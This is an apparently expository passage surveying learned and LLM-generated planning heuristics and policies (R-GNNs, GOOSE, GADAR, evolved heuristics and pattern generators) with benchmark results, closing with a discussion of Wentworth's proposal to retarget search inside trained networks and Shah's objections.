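The Level 1 figures exclude the five puzzles with a predicate that was absent from training, so the search's 76% coverage applies only to predicates the network was trained on. Running the network on those five would have been informative, because they are the closest these benchmarks come to testing an untrained predicate.

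LAMA solved 60 Level 1 puzzles. On the puzzles that both methods solved, the learned heuristic needed about a thirtieth as many expansions as LAMA and found shorter plans. But it took an average of 576 seconds per solved puzzle, compared with 41 for LAMA.

### When search does worse than a greedy policy

Search improves on a poor policy in PushWorld, but on the competition's instances it often solves fewer problems than a good policy does alone. With the same network, adding search lowers coverage from 100% to 27% in Spanner, from 61% to 33% in Satellite and from 100% to 79% in Blocksworld. Coverage rises only in Sokoban, from 14% to 32%, and in Floortile, from 20% to 28%.

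This differs from the corridor example, in which greedy best-first search recovered from a wrong value that trapped the greedy policy. The corridor has only eleven cells, so the search could try the alternatives. Here it had to stop after 10,000 expansions or one hour.

Aichmüller and colleagues give two explanations. The first is the branching factor, the number of actions available in a state. In the competition's large instances, this number is so high that a search is unlikely to get through the alternatives, and the network takes time to evaluate them all. Searches with the learned heuristic more often failed by reaching the one-hour limit, whereas searches with the FF heuristic typically failed by using up their 10,000 expansions.

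The second explanation is poor calibration across states. A greedy policy compares the values of actions in one state. Weighted A* compares actions in different states, using

f(s, a) = g(s) + 2 × Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of a plan that starts with action a. On training instances, the values were eventually good enough for both purposes, and the search expanded few states outside the final plan. On larger instances, the comparison across states deteriorated sooner than the ranking within each state.

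For example, suppose the goal is 200 steps away, but the network was trained on no plan longer than about 100 steps. At first, it gives the right action in every state a value of 100 and a wrong action 101, so the greedy policy makes no mistakes. In the search, the wrong action in the starting state has f = 0 + 2 × 101 = 202. The right actions along the correct path have f = 200, then 201, 202 and 203, because g grows while the estimate stays the same. After at most three correct steps, the search goes back and tries the wrong action from the start. It then does the same with other alternatives, and their number multiplies. If the estimates fell by 1 with each correct step, f would be 200, 199, 198 and so on, and the search would go straight to the goal.

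The two explanations do not apply equally to every domain. In Spanner, an agent can do little except pick up a spanner at its location or walk on, so the branching factor is small compared with Childsnack's millions of actions. Yet even on the small Spanner instances that both heuristics solved, search with the learned heuristic expanded 981 nodes for plans of 14 steps, while search with the FF heuristic expanded 64. Poor calibration is therefore the likelier cause in Spanner. In Blocksworld, search with the learned heuristic expanded only 29 nodes for plans of 29 steps. Its guidance was therefore excellent on small instances and must have failed on larger ones, which either explanation could account for.

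The FF heuristic also has trouble in Spanner, where it and LAMA each solve 33% of the instances, probably just the easy ones. A spanner breaks after one use, but not in the delete relaxation, so one spanner seems enough for every nut. The agent cannot walk back for more. Picking up every spanner avoids the problem without estimating any distance.

Sokoban is different because a single bad push can make the goal unreachable, and no known simple rule prevents this. After such a push, a search can return to an earlier state, but a policy cannot. The Sokoban instances that search solved were probably also mostly easy, since their plans averaged 30 steps. On a separate set of 1,000 Sokoban puzzles of the same size as in training, the greedy policy solved 681, and weighted A* solved all of them with an average of 207 expansions. Search helps most when the instances are close enough to the training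 set for the values to remain comparable.

### Ranking actions and estimating distances

The difference between the two uses of the network can be written as an error that depends on the state. Suppose that

Q(s, a) = Q*(s, a) + e(s),

where Q* is the true cost. A greedy policy still chooses an optimal action in every state, whatever the function e is, because all the actions in a state share the same error. Weighted A* is unaffected only if e(s) is the same everywhere, as with the constant that a program can subtract when the goal moves. If e varies between states, it can change the order of the search.

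The architecture may encourage such errors. Aichmüller and colleagues point out that the network scores all the actions of a state in the context of one another, which helps it to rank them but does nothing to make scores comparable between states. In an instance with 488 blocks, the summary of the whole state, which enters into every action's value, may also be unlike any that occurred in training, and an error from this source would tend to shift all the action values in the state together. (This last step is an inference from the design.)

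The results therefore support the claim that, in Blocksworld, the network has learned which action to take next for much larger goals, but not the broader claim that it has learned the distance to any goal. The choice of action can depend on a local fact, such as whether a block lies on top of another that still has to move, while the number of remaining steps depends on all the blocks. The network can thus rank actions correctly for a goal with hundreds of facts even when its estimate of the remaining steps is far off.

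Training with a penalty on untaken actions relies on the same distinction. Aichmüller and colleagues suggest making the values more comparable across states, or using the learned heuristic alongside the FF heuristic, each with its own open list, as in LAMA.

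## Transfer to domains never seen in training

The R-GNN that solved a Blocksworld instance with 488 blocks cannot run on Gripper. It has one small function for each Blocksworld predicate and none for Gripper's carry(ball, gripper), so it cannot turn that fact into messages and produces no value. When only a goal predicate is untrained, it still produces a value, though an unreliable one.

Sharing weights between predicates does not by itself let a network transfer to unseen domains. Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced GABAR, a policy network that applies the same functions to every predicate, in *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning*. It distinguishes predicates by a label with positions reserved for each one, so the label's length depends on the domain. A longer label can cover several training domains, but a predicate from a domain outside that set still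 has no position.

### Roles instead of names

The network doesn't need names if its input includes the domain's action schemas. A program can then describe each predicate by which actions require it, make it true or make it false. In Gripper, the action pick makes carry true, and drop requires carry and puts the ball in its goal room. In Miconic, board makes boarded true, and depart requires boarded and delivers the passenger. Described this way, the two pairs of actions have the same structure, which a network could learn in one domain and use in the other. Generated heuristics such as h-add already depend on preconditions and effects rather than names.

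*Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* (Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2019) introduced STRIPS-HGN, an early attempt to learn a heuristic from such a description. The network's input has only two bits per fact, which record whether the fact is true and whether it belongs to the goal. Shen et al. trained it on Gripper and on Zenotravel, a domain about flying passengers between cities, and tested it on Blocksworld instances with four to eight blocks. Search with the learned heuristic solved 88% of these on average, while search with h-max, h-add or LM-cut, and even blind search, solved all of them. The learned heuristic led to fewer expansions than h-max or blind search, but each evaluation was slow.

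### GOOSE's graph of the lifted task

STRIPS-HGN has to list every possible action of an instance. GOOSE can avoid this by using the lifted task, in which the action schemas remain templates. *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2023) represents this task as a graph with a node for each object, predicate, action schema, and fact in the state or the goal. Other nodes represent argument positions, to distinguish on(b1, b2) from on(b2, b1). Each edge between a schema and a predicate is labelled as a precondition, an added fact or a deleted fact. The network has one set of weights for each edge label, and the labels are the same in every domain.

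Chen and colleagues also tried grounded graphs, which have a node for every possible action of the instance. For domain-independent training, they used optimal plans from the 1998 to 2018 planning competitions, excluding the eight test domains. They then ran greedy best-first search with the learned heuristic for up to ten minutes per instance. The table shows the number of instances solved, with the better of the two grounded graphs in the last column. Visitsome is a version of Visitall where the agent only has to visit some of the cells.

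| Domain (instances) | Blind search | FF heuristic | Lifted graph, trained on this domain | Lifted graph, domain held out | Grounded graph, domain held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld (90) | 0 | 19 | 62 | 6 | 9 |
| Ferry (90) | 0 | 90 | 88 | 2 | 28 |
| Gripper (18) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Sliding tiles (50) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sokoban (90) | 74 | 90 | 34 | 15 | 45 |
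| Spanner (90) | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Visitall (90) | 0 | 6 | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Visitsome (90) | 3 | 26 | 65 | 15 | 73 |
| Total (608) | 78 | 285 | 371 | 47 | 182 |

The FF heuristic, which needs no training, solved 285 instances, over 100 more than the better held-out network. The network was ahead only in Visitall and Visitsome. The test setup somewhat favored the networks, because they ran on a graphics processor and because Chen and colleagues trained five of them and kept the one that solved the most validation instances, which came from the test domains.

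The lifted graph gave the best results when the network was trained on the test domain and the worst when that domain was held out. Chen and colleagues point out that in some domains, counting the true facts of each predicate is enough to compute the exact distance to the goal. A network can learn how to weight these counts in one domain, but the right weights probably differ in another.

The same group's later heuristics, based on Weisfeiler-Leman features, are again each specific to one domain. *Return to Tradition* (2024) describes them as the first learned heuristics to surpass the FF heuristic, on the benchmarks of the 2023 learning track.

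### Why message passing cannot compute h-add on the lifted graph

On a grounded graph, a network can imitate the calculation of h-add. One round sums the costs of each action's preconditions, and the next sets each fact's cost to the lowest sum among the actions that achieve it, plus 1. Chen and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for all tasks in which this calculation converges within a fixed number of rounds and the result stays below a fixed bound.

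They also prove that no weights can do this on the lifted graph. Their proof uses two tasks with abstract predicates, illustrated here with people sending letters. The action send(x, y) requires written(x, y) and makes delivered(x, y) true. The goal is delivered(Ann, Bob) and delivered(Bob, Ann). In the first task, Ann has written to Bob and Bob to Ann, so h-add is 2. In the second, each has written only to themselves, so the goal is unreachable and h-add is infinite.

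In both tasks, each person appears once as the first argument of a written fact and once as the second. The tasks differ only in whether both appearances are in the same fact. Ann and Bob have the same vector in every round, so message passing cannot distinguish the tasks, and the network returns the same value for both. In the grounded graph, send(Ann, Bob) has its own node, linked to a fact that is true in one task and false in the other.

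Another theorem covers all of their graphs, including the grounded ones. It uses pairs of tasks with n goal facts. In one task, every goal fact needs its own chain of preparatory actions, and in the other, a single chain is enough for all of them. The optimal costs are n² and 2n − 1, or 100 and 19 for n = 10, but the network gives both tasks the same estimate. So no such network can approximate the optimal cost in every possible task. It may still do so within a particular domain, where such pairs may never occur.

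### From a heuristic to a policy

A heuristic only has to return a number, because the search generates the actions, but a policy has to choose an action and the objects it involves. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, October 2026) presents a policy network that can do this in domains absent from its training. It keeps GABAR's network and changes the graph that the network receives.

The lower part of the graph describes the instance, with nodes for its objects, the facts of the state and goal, and the action schemas. The upper part describes the domain, with a node for each predicate and one for each place a predicate occurs in a schema's preconditions or effects. Two more sets of links make this description usable.

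The binding layer shows why an action is possible. In the three-block instance, unstack(b3, b2) is possible at the start, so the program links b3 to the unstack schema's preconditions on(x, y) and clear(x), and links b2 to on(x, y).

The chain layer links the effects of actions to the preconditions they supply in other actions. In Gripper, it links the carry effect of pick to the carry precondition of drop. Without this link, the two are connected only through the node for carry, which merges the messages from every place where carry occurs, so the information about which action supplies which is lost. The program also marks each action schema with its distance from the goal along these links, capped at 3. Drop gets 0 because it adds the kind of fact that the goal contains, while pick and move get 1. The marks change with the goal. In Blocksworld, stack gets 0 for the goal on(b1, b2), and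 put-down gets 0 for the goal ontable(b3).

The last group of links connects objects to any unachieved goal fact that a possible action would achieve, and to any true fact that it would delete. In the letters example, only the solvable task has these links to goal facts.

To choose an action, the network scores the schema nodes and picks one, then scores the object nodes once for each of the schema's arguments. The network's size does not depend on the number of predicates, schemas or objects, and renaming them does not change its input.

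### Eight domains, each held out in turn

Mangannavar and colleagues held out each of eight domains in turn. They trained the policy to imitate LAMA's first plans for small instances of the other seven, then tested it on 300 mostly much larger instances of the held-out domain. In Grid, an agent needs keys to get through locked doors. The policy had at most 500 steps per instance. It did not search, but whenever it returned to an earlier state, the program that ran it picked again from its proposed actions. The same program ran the random policy in the table. All figures are coverage in percent.

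| Domain | Random, held out | Without chain layer, held out | GADAR, held out | GADAR, trained on seven domains including this one | GADAR, trained on this domain alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 1.0 | 23.0 | 74.6 | 95.5 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 61.9 | 41.2 |
| Visitall | 6.0 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Grid | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.6 | 87.5 |
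| Logistics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 47.9 | 85.4 |
| Rovers | 5.2 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |

Transfer to new domains works, but only to a limited extent. GADAR did better than random choice in each of the eight held-out domains without training on any instance of that domain. A control network that identified predicates and schemas by name solved none of the held-out instances, and its first choice of action was possible in fewer than 1% of states. In the domains it had trained on, the control averaged 58.9%, about the same as GADAR.

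The increase from 0.6% to 22.6% cannot be attributed to the chain layer alone, because the same step added the links to goal facts and the goal marks, and Mangannavar and colleagues did not test these separately. Each configuration was trained only once.

Visitall accounts for much of the average, which falls to 16.1% without it. In Visitall, moving to an unvisited cell immediately achieves a goal fact, and the new links show this directly. The 68% may therefore require little lookahead. The paper describes a control that always takes such an action when available, but prints a dash in place of its result. GADAR still found much shorter plans than random choice on small Visitall instances. It solved all of them with plans averaging 36 steps, while random choice solved 99.7% with plans averaging 107. LAMA's plans averaged 29 steps.

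The averages of 58.3% and 59.3% suggest that one policy can serve seven domains with little overall loss of coverage, but the effect varied widely by domain. Training on other domains as well raised coverage from 54.0% to 81.1% in Visitall and lowered it from 85.4% to 47.9% in Spanner. The dedicated GADAR models are also a weak baseline, since GABAR, which has labels for its domain's predicates, averaged 92.5% on similar instances with a limit of 1,000 steps.

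### Trucks and airplanes

In Logistics, trucks carry packages within a city and airplanes carry them between cities. The actions load-truck and load-airplane have the same preconditions and effects except for the type of vehicle. Suppose a package, a truck and an airplane are all at an airport, and the package's destination is in another city. Only loading it onto the airplane helps, but a description that ignores names gives the two actions the same features. To distinguish them, the network would have to connect each loading action to the actions that move the vehicle, since a truck can drive only within its city.

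More training data from the same domain did not help. GADAR solved only 3.1% of the Logistics instances after training on Logistics alone. The control with names solved 18.6%, so names do help, but that is far below GABAR's 79%. Confusing trucks with airplanes is therefore probably not the only cause of GADAR's low score.

Similar structure between domains does not guarantee transfer. Gripper and Miconic both involve picking something up and delivering it, but GADAR solved only 6% of the instances when Gripper was held out and 19% when Miconic was held out.

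### Why GADAR ranks actions

Mangannavar and colleagues argue that a network for many domains should rank actions because different domains have no common scale of distance. In Visitall, one more unvisited cell often means one more step, while in Gripper, one more ball means picking it up, dropping it and usually moving between rooms. A network that has learned one of these rates will misjudge distances in the other domain. GOOSE shows signs of this problem, since its domain-independent heuristics tended to overestimate distances in Visitall and underestimate them in Sokoban. Ranking actions only requires comparing options within one state. For the same reason, GADAR's goal marks are categories instead of numbers.

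Within a single domain, there is strong evidence for ranking over estimating distances. A version of GABAR that kept its graph but was trained to estimate distances had an average coverage of 12.1% on the largest instances, compared with 89.2% for the original. Across domains, the argument is untested because there is no version of GADAR that estimates distances. Estimates on the wrong scale also need not ruin a search, since greedy best-first search depends only on their order. Hao, Trevizan and colleagues call learning a heuristic directly "overly restrictive" for this kind of search and train networks to rank states instead.

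### Compared with a planner that needs no training

The GADAR paper does not report how many of its test instances LAMA can solve. With Blocksworld held out of training, GADAR solved 23% of its Blocksworld test instances, which follow the size ranges of GABAR's (11 to 40 blocks). LAMA, which also had no training in Blocksworld, solved all of Ståhlberg and Geffner's somewhat larger instances. LAMA searches and GADAR does not, so a greedy policy using the FF heuristic would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

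A learned heuristic can outperform the FF heuristic when the new domain differs only slightly from those in training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network on random move sets, and it solved every test instance of the ordinary 15-puzzle within 200 seconds. A* with the FF heuristic solved 80.8% in the same time.

For larger differences, the results suggest that learned policies and generated heuristics have different strengths. GADAR's three best held-out domains were Visitall, Spanner and Blocksworld, the same three in which the FF heuristic solved the smallest share of instances in GOOSE's tests. However, the two papers used different instances, and random choice also had its best results in Spanner and Visitall, so GADAR's success in those two domains may be partly because aimless moves do little harm there.

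## Heuristics written as programs by language models

FF's programmers wrote its code to work in every domain, whereas GOOSE and GADAR learned to generalize from examples. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and computer code, can instead read the description of a domain and write a heuristic for it as an ordinary program. The planner then runs the program on every instance, passing it the state and that instance's goal, without calling the language model again.

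The resulting program generates heuristics for one domain. It takes the goal as an explicit argument, as an R-GNN does, but a person can read its code to see how it uses the goal.

### One program for a whole domain

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, prompted a language model with the domain's PDDL file, the smallest and largest training instances, parts of the planner's code, a checklist, and example heuristics for Gripper and Logistics, two domains not used for testing. The model independently wrote 25 programs for each domain. Each program guided greedy best-first search on the training instances, and the one that solved the most instances became the domain's heuristic.

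The planner was Pyperplan, which is written in Python. It supports neither Ferry nor Satellite, two of the ten domains in the 2023 learning track, so the tests cover the other eight, with 720 instances. In the table, the two Pyperplan results come from Corrêa and colleagues. The others are sums over the same eight domains, taken from *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, where Chen and colleagues ran the baselines on a different type of processor.

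| Method | Instances solved of 720 |
| --- | --- |
| FF heuristic in Pyperplan | 243 |
| FF heuristic, as run by Chen and colleagues | 297 |
| Weisfeiler-Leman features | 373 |
| Generated heuristics in Pyperplan | 373 |
| LAMA | 400 |

The two FF results use the same heuristic and search algorithm, so the difference between them shows roughly how much Python hurts performance. The generated heuristics ran in the same slow Python planner, while the Weisfeiler-Leman features ran in optimized C++ code, so the generated heuristics probably guide the search better than their tie suggests.

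The generated heuristics solved more instances than LAMA in Spanner (70 against 30) but fewer in Rovers (32 against 67). The R-GNN was also strong in Spanner and weak in Rovers. The 1-WL limit hampered the R-GNN in Rovers, but that limit does not apply to ordinary programs, so the generated heuristics did poorly there because the language model did not write a good enough one.

Newer models write better heuristics. In May 2026, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp repeated the procedure with Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. The resulting heuristics, still run in Pyperplan, solved 449 instances in the same eight domains with a limit of five minutes per instance. LAMA solved 400 with a limit of 30 minutes.

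Chen and colleagues also asked the models to write policies, programs that choose the next action directly. Across the ten domains, the policies solved 563 of 900 instances, compared with 397 for heuristics written by the same models and 557 for LAMA. The policies solved every instance in six domains and none in Floortile or Sokoban. Some of their Transport plans cost about 100 times as much as LAMA's, because the code sometimes picked random actions that undid earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues used the training instances to choose, for each domain, either the policy alone or a search that combined it with a heuristic, the total rose to 630.

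### Where the code uses the goal

One of the Blocksworld programs that Corrêa and colleagues print first uses the goal facts to build a lookup table, `goal_parent`, which records what each block should stand on. For the goal on(b1, b2), the table maps b1 to b2. If the goal changes to on(b2, b3), the same code produces a table that maps b2 to b3. The program can then compare the table with the current state. The code doesn't refer to any particular block, so it needs no changes for a new goal or a fourth block.

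The Spanner program also stores the goal facts when it starts but never uses them, so its estimate for a state is the same whatever the goal is. For example, it would return the same number for tightening one nut as for tightening all of them. It is therefore still a goal-specific heuristic, even though it accepts a goal as input. This does no harm on the benchmark, presumably because the goal there is always to tighten all the nuts. The limitation is visible in the code but would not show up in a test on instances with the usual kind of goal.

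Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, have a language model write a new heuristic for each task instead of one for each domain, so a new goal requires another call to the model. Their approach can also handle problems that are hard to write in PDDL, such as those with complex numeric constraints.

### Heuristics evolved for every domain

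In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) aimed for programs that work in any domain, as FF does. Their system repeatedly prompts a language model to improve an existing C++ heuristic. If the new code fails to compile or run, a model gets up to four attempts to repair it. The system then tests the heuristic on 100 training instances from ten domains.

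An instance counts as solved if the search finishes within a limit T, which is 30 seconds or 1.3 times FF's own time, whichever is longer. If the search takes t seconds, the score for that instance is

0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − log t / log T),

with a full score of 1 for anything under one second and 0 for a failure. With T = 30, a search of 5.5 seconds scores about 0.62, and one that only just finishes scores 0.25. Counting solved instances alone would give the process little to work with, because a small improvement in a heuristic rarely solves an additional instance but often saves time.

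The system keeps its heuristics in a grid arranged by speed and by how few states the search evaluates. It compares a new program only with the one in the same cell, so it can keep both a slow, accurate heuristic and a fast, crude one. Each run lasted 320 rounds and cost between 16 and 33 dollars in model fees on average.

In the final test, Gestrin and Seipp ran greedy best-first search on 720 instances from eight domains of the 2023 learning track. The best evolved heuristic solved 368. The best of 19 hand-made heuristics, h-add, solved 352, and FF solved 350. A heuristic that counts the unmet goal facts, as STRIPS did in 1971, solved 334.

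The gain of 16 instances is probably somewhat inflated. Gestrin and Seipp made 18 runs and singled out this heuristic because it did best on the test set, which favors heuristics that did well partly by luck. A high training score also doesn't guarantee high coverage. The program with the highest training score, from an earlier run, solved only 306 test instances, although it was very fast on those.

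The winning heuristic is a variant of FF. When every action costs 1, it computes

h(s) = h-FF(s) + conflicts + the sum of min(c(g), h-FF(s)) over all unmet goal facts g,

where c(g) is the cost that h-add assigns to g. A conflict is a second change to the same variable in the relaxed plan, such as the position of the truck. It counts 1, or 2 if the goal specifies that variable.

In the earlier delivery task, the truck is at A, the package is at B and the goal is "package at C". By hand calculation, FF contributes 4. The truck's position changes twice in the relaxed plan, which adds 1, and the package's position also changes twice, which adds 2. The last term is min(5, 4) = 4, for a total of 11. The true cost is 4, but greedy best-first search depends only on the order of the estimates. If the truck must also end at A, the total rises to 12, whereas FF gives 4 for both goals, so the evolved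 heuristic captures a little of what the delete relaxation ignores. It doesn't resolve the tie that could trap a greedy policy in that task, because once the package is loaded, it gives 8 whether the truck has driven on to C or back to A.

Before the search, the program that solved 306 instances takes each variable in the goal separately and calculates how far each of its values is from the required one. During the search, it adds up these distances, giving more weight to variables that depend on many others. The code applies to any task, but the stored distances are correct only for the goal they were calculated for.

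### What a generated heuristic can guarantee

Every plan the search returns is valid even if the generated heuristic is inaccurate, because the planner itself applies the actions and tests the goal. In a finite state space, greedy best-first search can miss an existing plan only if the program wrongly returns infinity for a state. Chen and colleagues prevent this by replacing infinity with a large number. None of these heuristics is guaranteed to be admissible.

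Pereira and colleagues addressed part of this problem by choosing a property that a program can check. A heuristic h is *direct* if every state reachable from the initial state through moves that lower h is either a goal state or has a successor with a lower value. Hill climbing, which always moves to a successor with a lower value and keeps no list of alternatives, then reaches the goal without getting stuck, even if the values are not close to the true distances.

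When a candidate violates the property on a training instance, the language model receives the state where it failed, the heuristic's value there and the values of all successors, and then writes a new version. One such failure occurred in Blocksworld, with b1 on b2, b3 on b4, and a goal that exchanges b1 and b3. The first program counted 2 for each misplaced block, which gives 4. It also added 2 for certain deadlocks, but it recognized this one only when the hand was holding a block. Lifting either block therefore raised the value to 5, so hill climbing found no successor with a lower value. The repaired program records which block is in the way of each misplaced block, finds that b1 and b3 block each other, and adds the 2 before either is lifted. The initial value is now 6, which is the true cost, and it falls to 5 after the first move.

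This is the same four-block state that the R-GNN could not distinguish from its goal, except for the names of the blocks. An ordinary program can easily find the loop of arrows.

Of the 900 test instances, the direct heuristics solved 623.3 on average over three runs, with five minutes per instance. The best of 25 independent programs, used in greedy best-first search, solved 573, and FF solved 298. Repair also needed far fewer programs, 3.4 per domain on average. When Pereira and colleagues used hill climbing with the heuristics chosen from the 25 programs, it solved only 430 instances, so the improvement comes from the heuristics being direct and not from the simpler algorithm.

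The checker examines only small training instances, for at most 30 seconds each, so passing it proves nothing about larger ones. In practice the property held up well. Of 2,700 test runs, only one stopped at a state with no better successor, and all the other failures were timeouts. In Sokoban, the heuristics solved 30 of 90 instances. No fast rule for Sokoban is known, so the programs there may do much of the work of a search inside the calculation of h. Hill climbing would then be free of search only in the outer loop. (This is a guess from the timeouts, not something that Pereira and colleagues report.)

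### Programs that choose patterns

A pattern database is admissible for any pattern, so a language model can choose the patterns without risking admissibility. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) therefore use a language model to evolve one program per domain. The program reads a task, including its initial state and goal, and returns a list of patterns. The planner builds the pattern databases for that task and runs A*. It divides the cost of each action among the databases so that the sum of their values is also admissible.

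In Transport, for example, one kind of pattern combines a package's starting place, its destination and the vehicles that could carry it. When the destination changes, the program puts a different fact into the pattern and the planner computes a new table. The rule for choosing patterns is general within the domain, but each table is still goal-specific, as in Edelkamp's planner.

Phung and colleagues evolved each program for 100 rounds on 129 training instances and tested it on 30 others. As a control, they kept each evolved pattern's size and goal facts but replaced its other facts with random ones. The strongest baselines choose patterns separately for each task by systematic enumeration.

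| Choice of patterns | Solved of 210 | Solved of 180, without Miconic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single facts | 40 | 37 |
| Evolved patterns with random facts | 41 | 38 |
| Evolved patterns | 61 | 57 |
| Enumeration, filtered for usefulness | 74 | 55 |
| Enumeration up to three facts | 75 | 55 |

The control shows that the programs learned which facts belong together. They still lost to enumeration overall because of Miconic, where they solved 4 instances and the best baseline solved 20. Patterns of three facts already capture most of what matters in that domain. The evolved patterns were best or tied for best in five of the seven domains, but they won only two outright, each by one instance (5 to 4 in Childsnack and 13 to 12 in Transport).

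The advantage of the evolved patterns is speed. On the 40 instances that all the non-random methods solved, the programs produced 1,230 patterns in total, compared with 49,157 for enumeration up to three facts. Fewer patterns mean fewer lookups per state, so the searches usually finished sooner than those with the strongest baselines, despite expanding more states. The filtered enumeration also spends up to 100 seconds per task choosing patterns, which the evolved programs do in almost no time.

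### Memorized planners and renamed symbols

Language models have probably read much of the planning literature, including descriptions of these benchmark domains and the code of published planners. Gestrin and Seipp found direct evidence of this when their models reproduced FF's algorithm in the winning heuristic. The models had received no copy of FF, and the program they started from returns almost no information, so Gestrin and Seipp conclude that they had memorized the algorithm. Memorization does not make the heuristic less useful, but it weakens the case that a model could devise something equally good for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

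Some of the test domains in that experiment may also not have been new. Gestrin and Seipp took their training instances from the Autoscale benchmark collection and state that its domains differ from those of the learning track. Phung and colleagues, who use both collections, list seven shared domains, including Blocksworld, Rovers and Transport. The test instances were new, but whether all the test domains were new depends on which ten domains were in the training set.

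Chen and colleagues tested for one form of memorization by replacing every name in the PDDL files with a meaningless symbol, such as p2 for a predicate or o1 for an object. If the models relied on recognizing words such as "block" or "truck", their programs should have done much worse. The heuristics instead solved at least three more instances in three domains and at least three fewer in two. The policies did worse in Blocksworld and Satellite, did better in one domain, and still solved every instance of Ferry, Miconic and Spanner.

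The models can therefore write working programs without familiar names. But renaming leaves the structure of the actions intact, and a model that has seen Blocksworld many times might recognize it from its four actions alone. A domain invented after the model's training would be a stricter test. Pereira and colleagues refer readers with this concern to analyses by Corrêa and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which they say cover both renamed domains and domains absent from the training data. Phung and colleagues leave testing their pattern generators on renamed domains to future work.

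## What the comparison says about search inside trained networks

Anyone who reads the Spanner program's code can see that it never uses the goal facts it stores, but a trained network's weights are much harder to read. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, therefore face the question of whether a network that plans contains a goal that someone could find and replace.

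John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed doing this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would find the network's search process and its internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then rewire the search to take that concept as its goal. This would remove the risk that training leaves the network with a different goal from the one its developers intended, though people would still have to choose the right goal.

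Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that changing the goal of an A* search also means changing the heuristic, because A* heuristics are "incredibly specific to the setting and goal". Wentworth replied that programs can generate heuristics automatically, and that heuristics tend to depend on the environment rather than the goal.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth gave the full argument in *What's General-Purpose Search* (August 2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. His argument has five steps.

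1. Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialized. Straight-line distance helps someone find a route but not moderate an online debate.
2. General methods for generating heuristics exist. Relaxation ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves what is left, and uses the solution to guide the search for a full solution. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance.
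3. Heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the exact goal. A busy person should pick a free time slot first, whether the plan is a workout or a trip to the movies.
4. Training favors compact and general machinery. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more of them can vary freely, so the policy takes up more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. If the training problems vary, a few general parts are more compact than many special ones.
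5. Search benefits from calling itself. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and one search process can find both if it accepts any goal.

Wentworth concluded that trained systems will probably contain search whose goal can be replaced. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that generality is useful in the world because agents often face problems whose answers they could not have memorized. Wentworth agreed that his argument had left this out.

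The second step is sound, since h-add and FF work in every domain that a planner can read. The third step is more doubtful. Wentworth supports it by pointing out that all problems in an environment share constraints, such as the laws of physics and a limited budget. He adds that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, so controlling those quantities helps with many goals.

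### Three meanings of "goal-agnostic"

Wentworth calls such heuristics goal-agnostic, which can mean three different things.

| Meaning | Example | What a new goal requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The heuristic ignores the goal | Pick a time slot first | Nothing |
| The heuristic accepts any goal as input | Straight-line distance | Passing in the new goal |
| A generator derives the heuristic anew for each goal | FF | Running the generator on the new task |

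A distance estimate that ignores the goal is of little use. If h(s) has to be admissible for every possible goal state, it can't be above 0 anywhere, because any state s could itself be the goal and have a true cost of 0. The search is then blind. The advice about time slots avoids this problem because it specifies which decision to make first and doesn't estimate distance. Blocksworld has a similar rule. Putting every block on the table is a sensible first stage for almost any set of towers, but the second stage, building them, depends on the goal.

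Straight-line distance does depend on the goal, because a program needs both end points to calculate it, even though the formula stays the same. It is also a weaker example than Wentworth suggests. He writes that it works decently for planning road trips, but Goldberg and Harrelson found that it gave almost no help on American road maps.

Pattern databases are the clearest counterexample to the third step. For the 8-puzzle, the distances stored in the table depend on the goal, even though the tiles and permitted moves do not. The program computes these distances from a relaxation of the puzzle in which it ignores the numbers on some tiles. Goals that share constraints therefore share a simplified problem, but its solution changes with the goal.

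Some parts of a heuristic can still be reused for a new goal. The abstraction often works, and so do stored distances to pivots, though pivots guided search much better on game maps than on the 8-puzzle. How much of a heuristic carries over therefore varies with the environment.

Wentworth's conclusion can still hold after this correction, because it requires only either a general way to generate heuristics or heuristics that work for many goals. A* with a heuristic generator, for example, can search for a plan for any goal it is given. But Shah's objection still applies, because the goal must be replaced everywhere the calculation uses it, and the network may have to relearn anything it precomputed for the old goal.

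### Whether training would produce a general search

Shah described two systems that might fit Wentworth's proposal. In the first, the rest of the system gives a search subroutine new subgoals as needed. The second is a single search with one goal built into its weights, and Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth meant the first, and would replace only the outermost goal, leaving the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah found this design plausible, but still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search.

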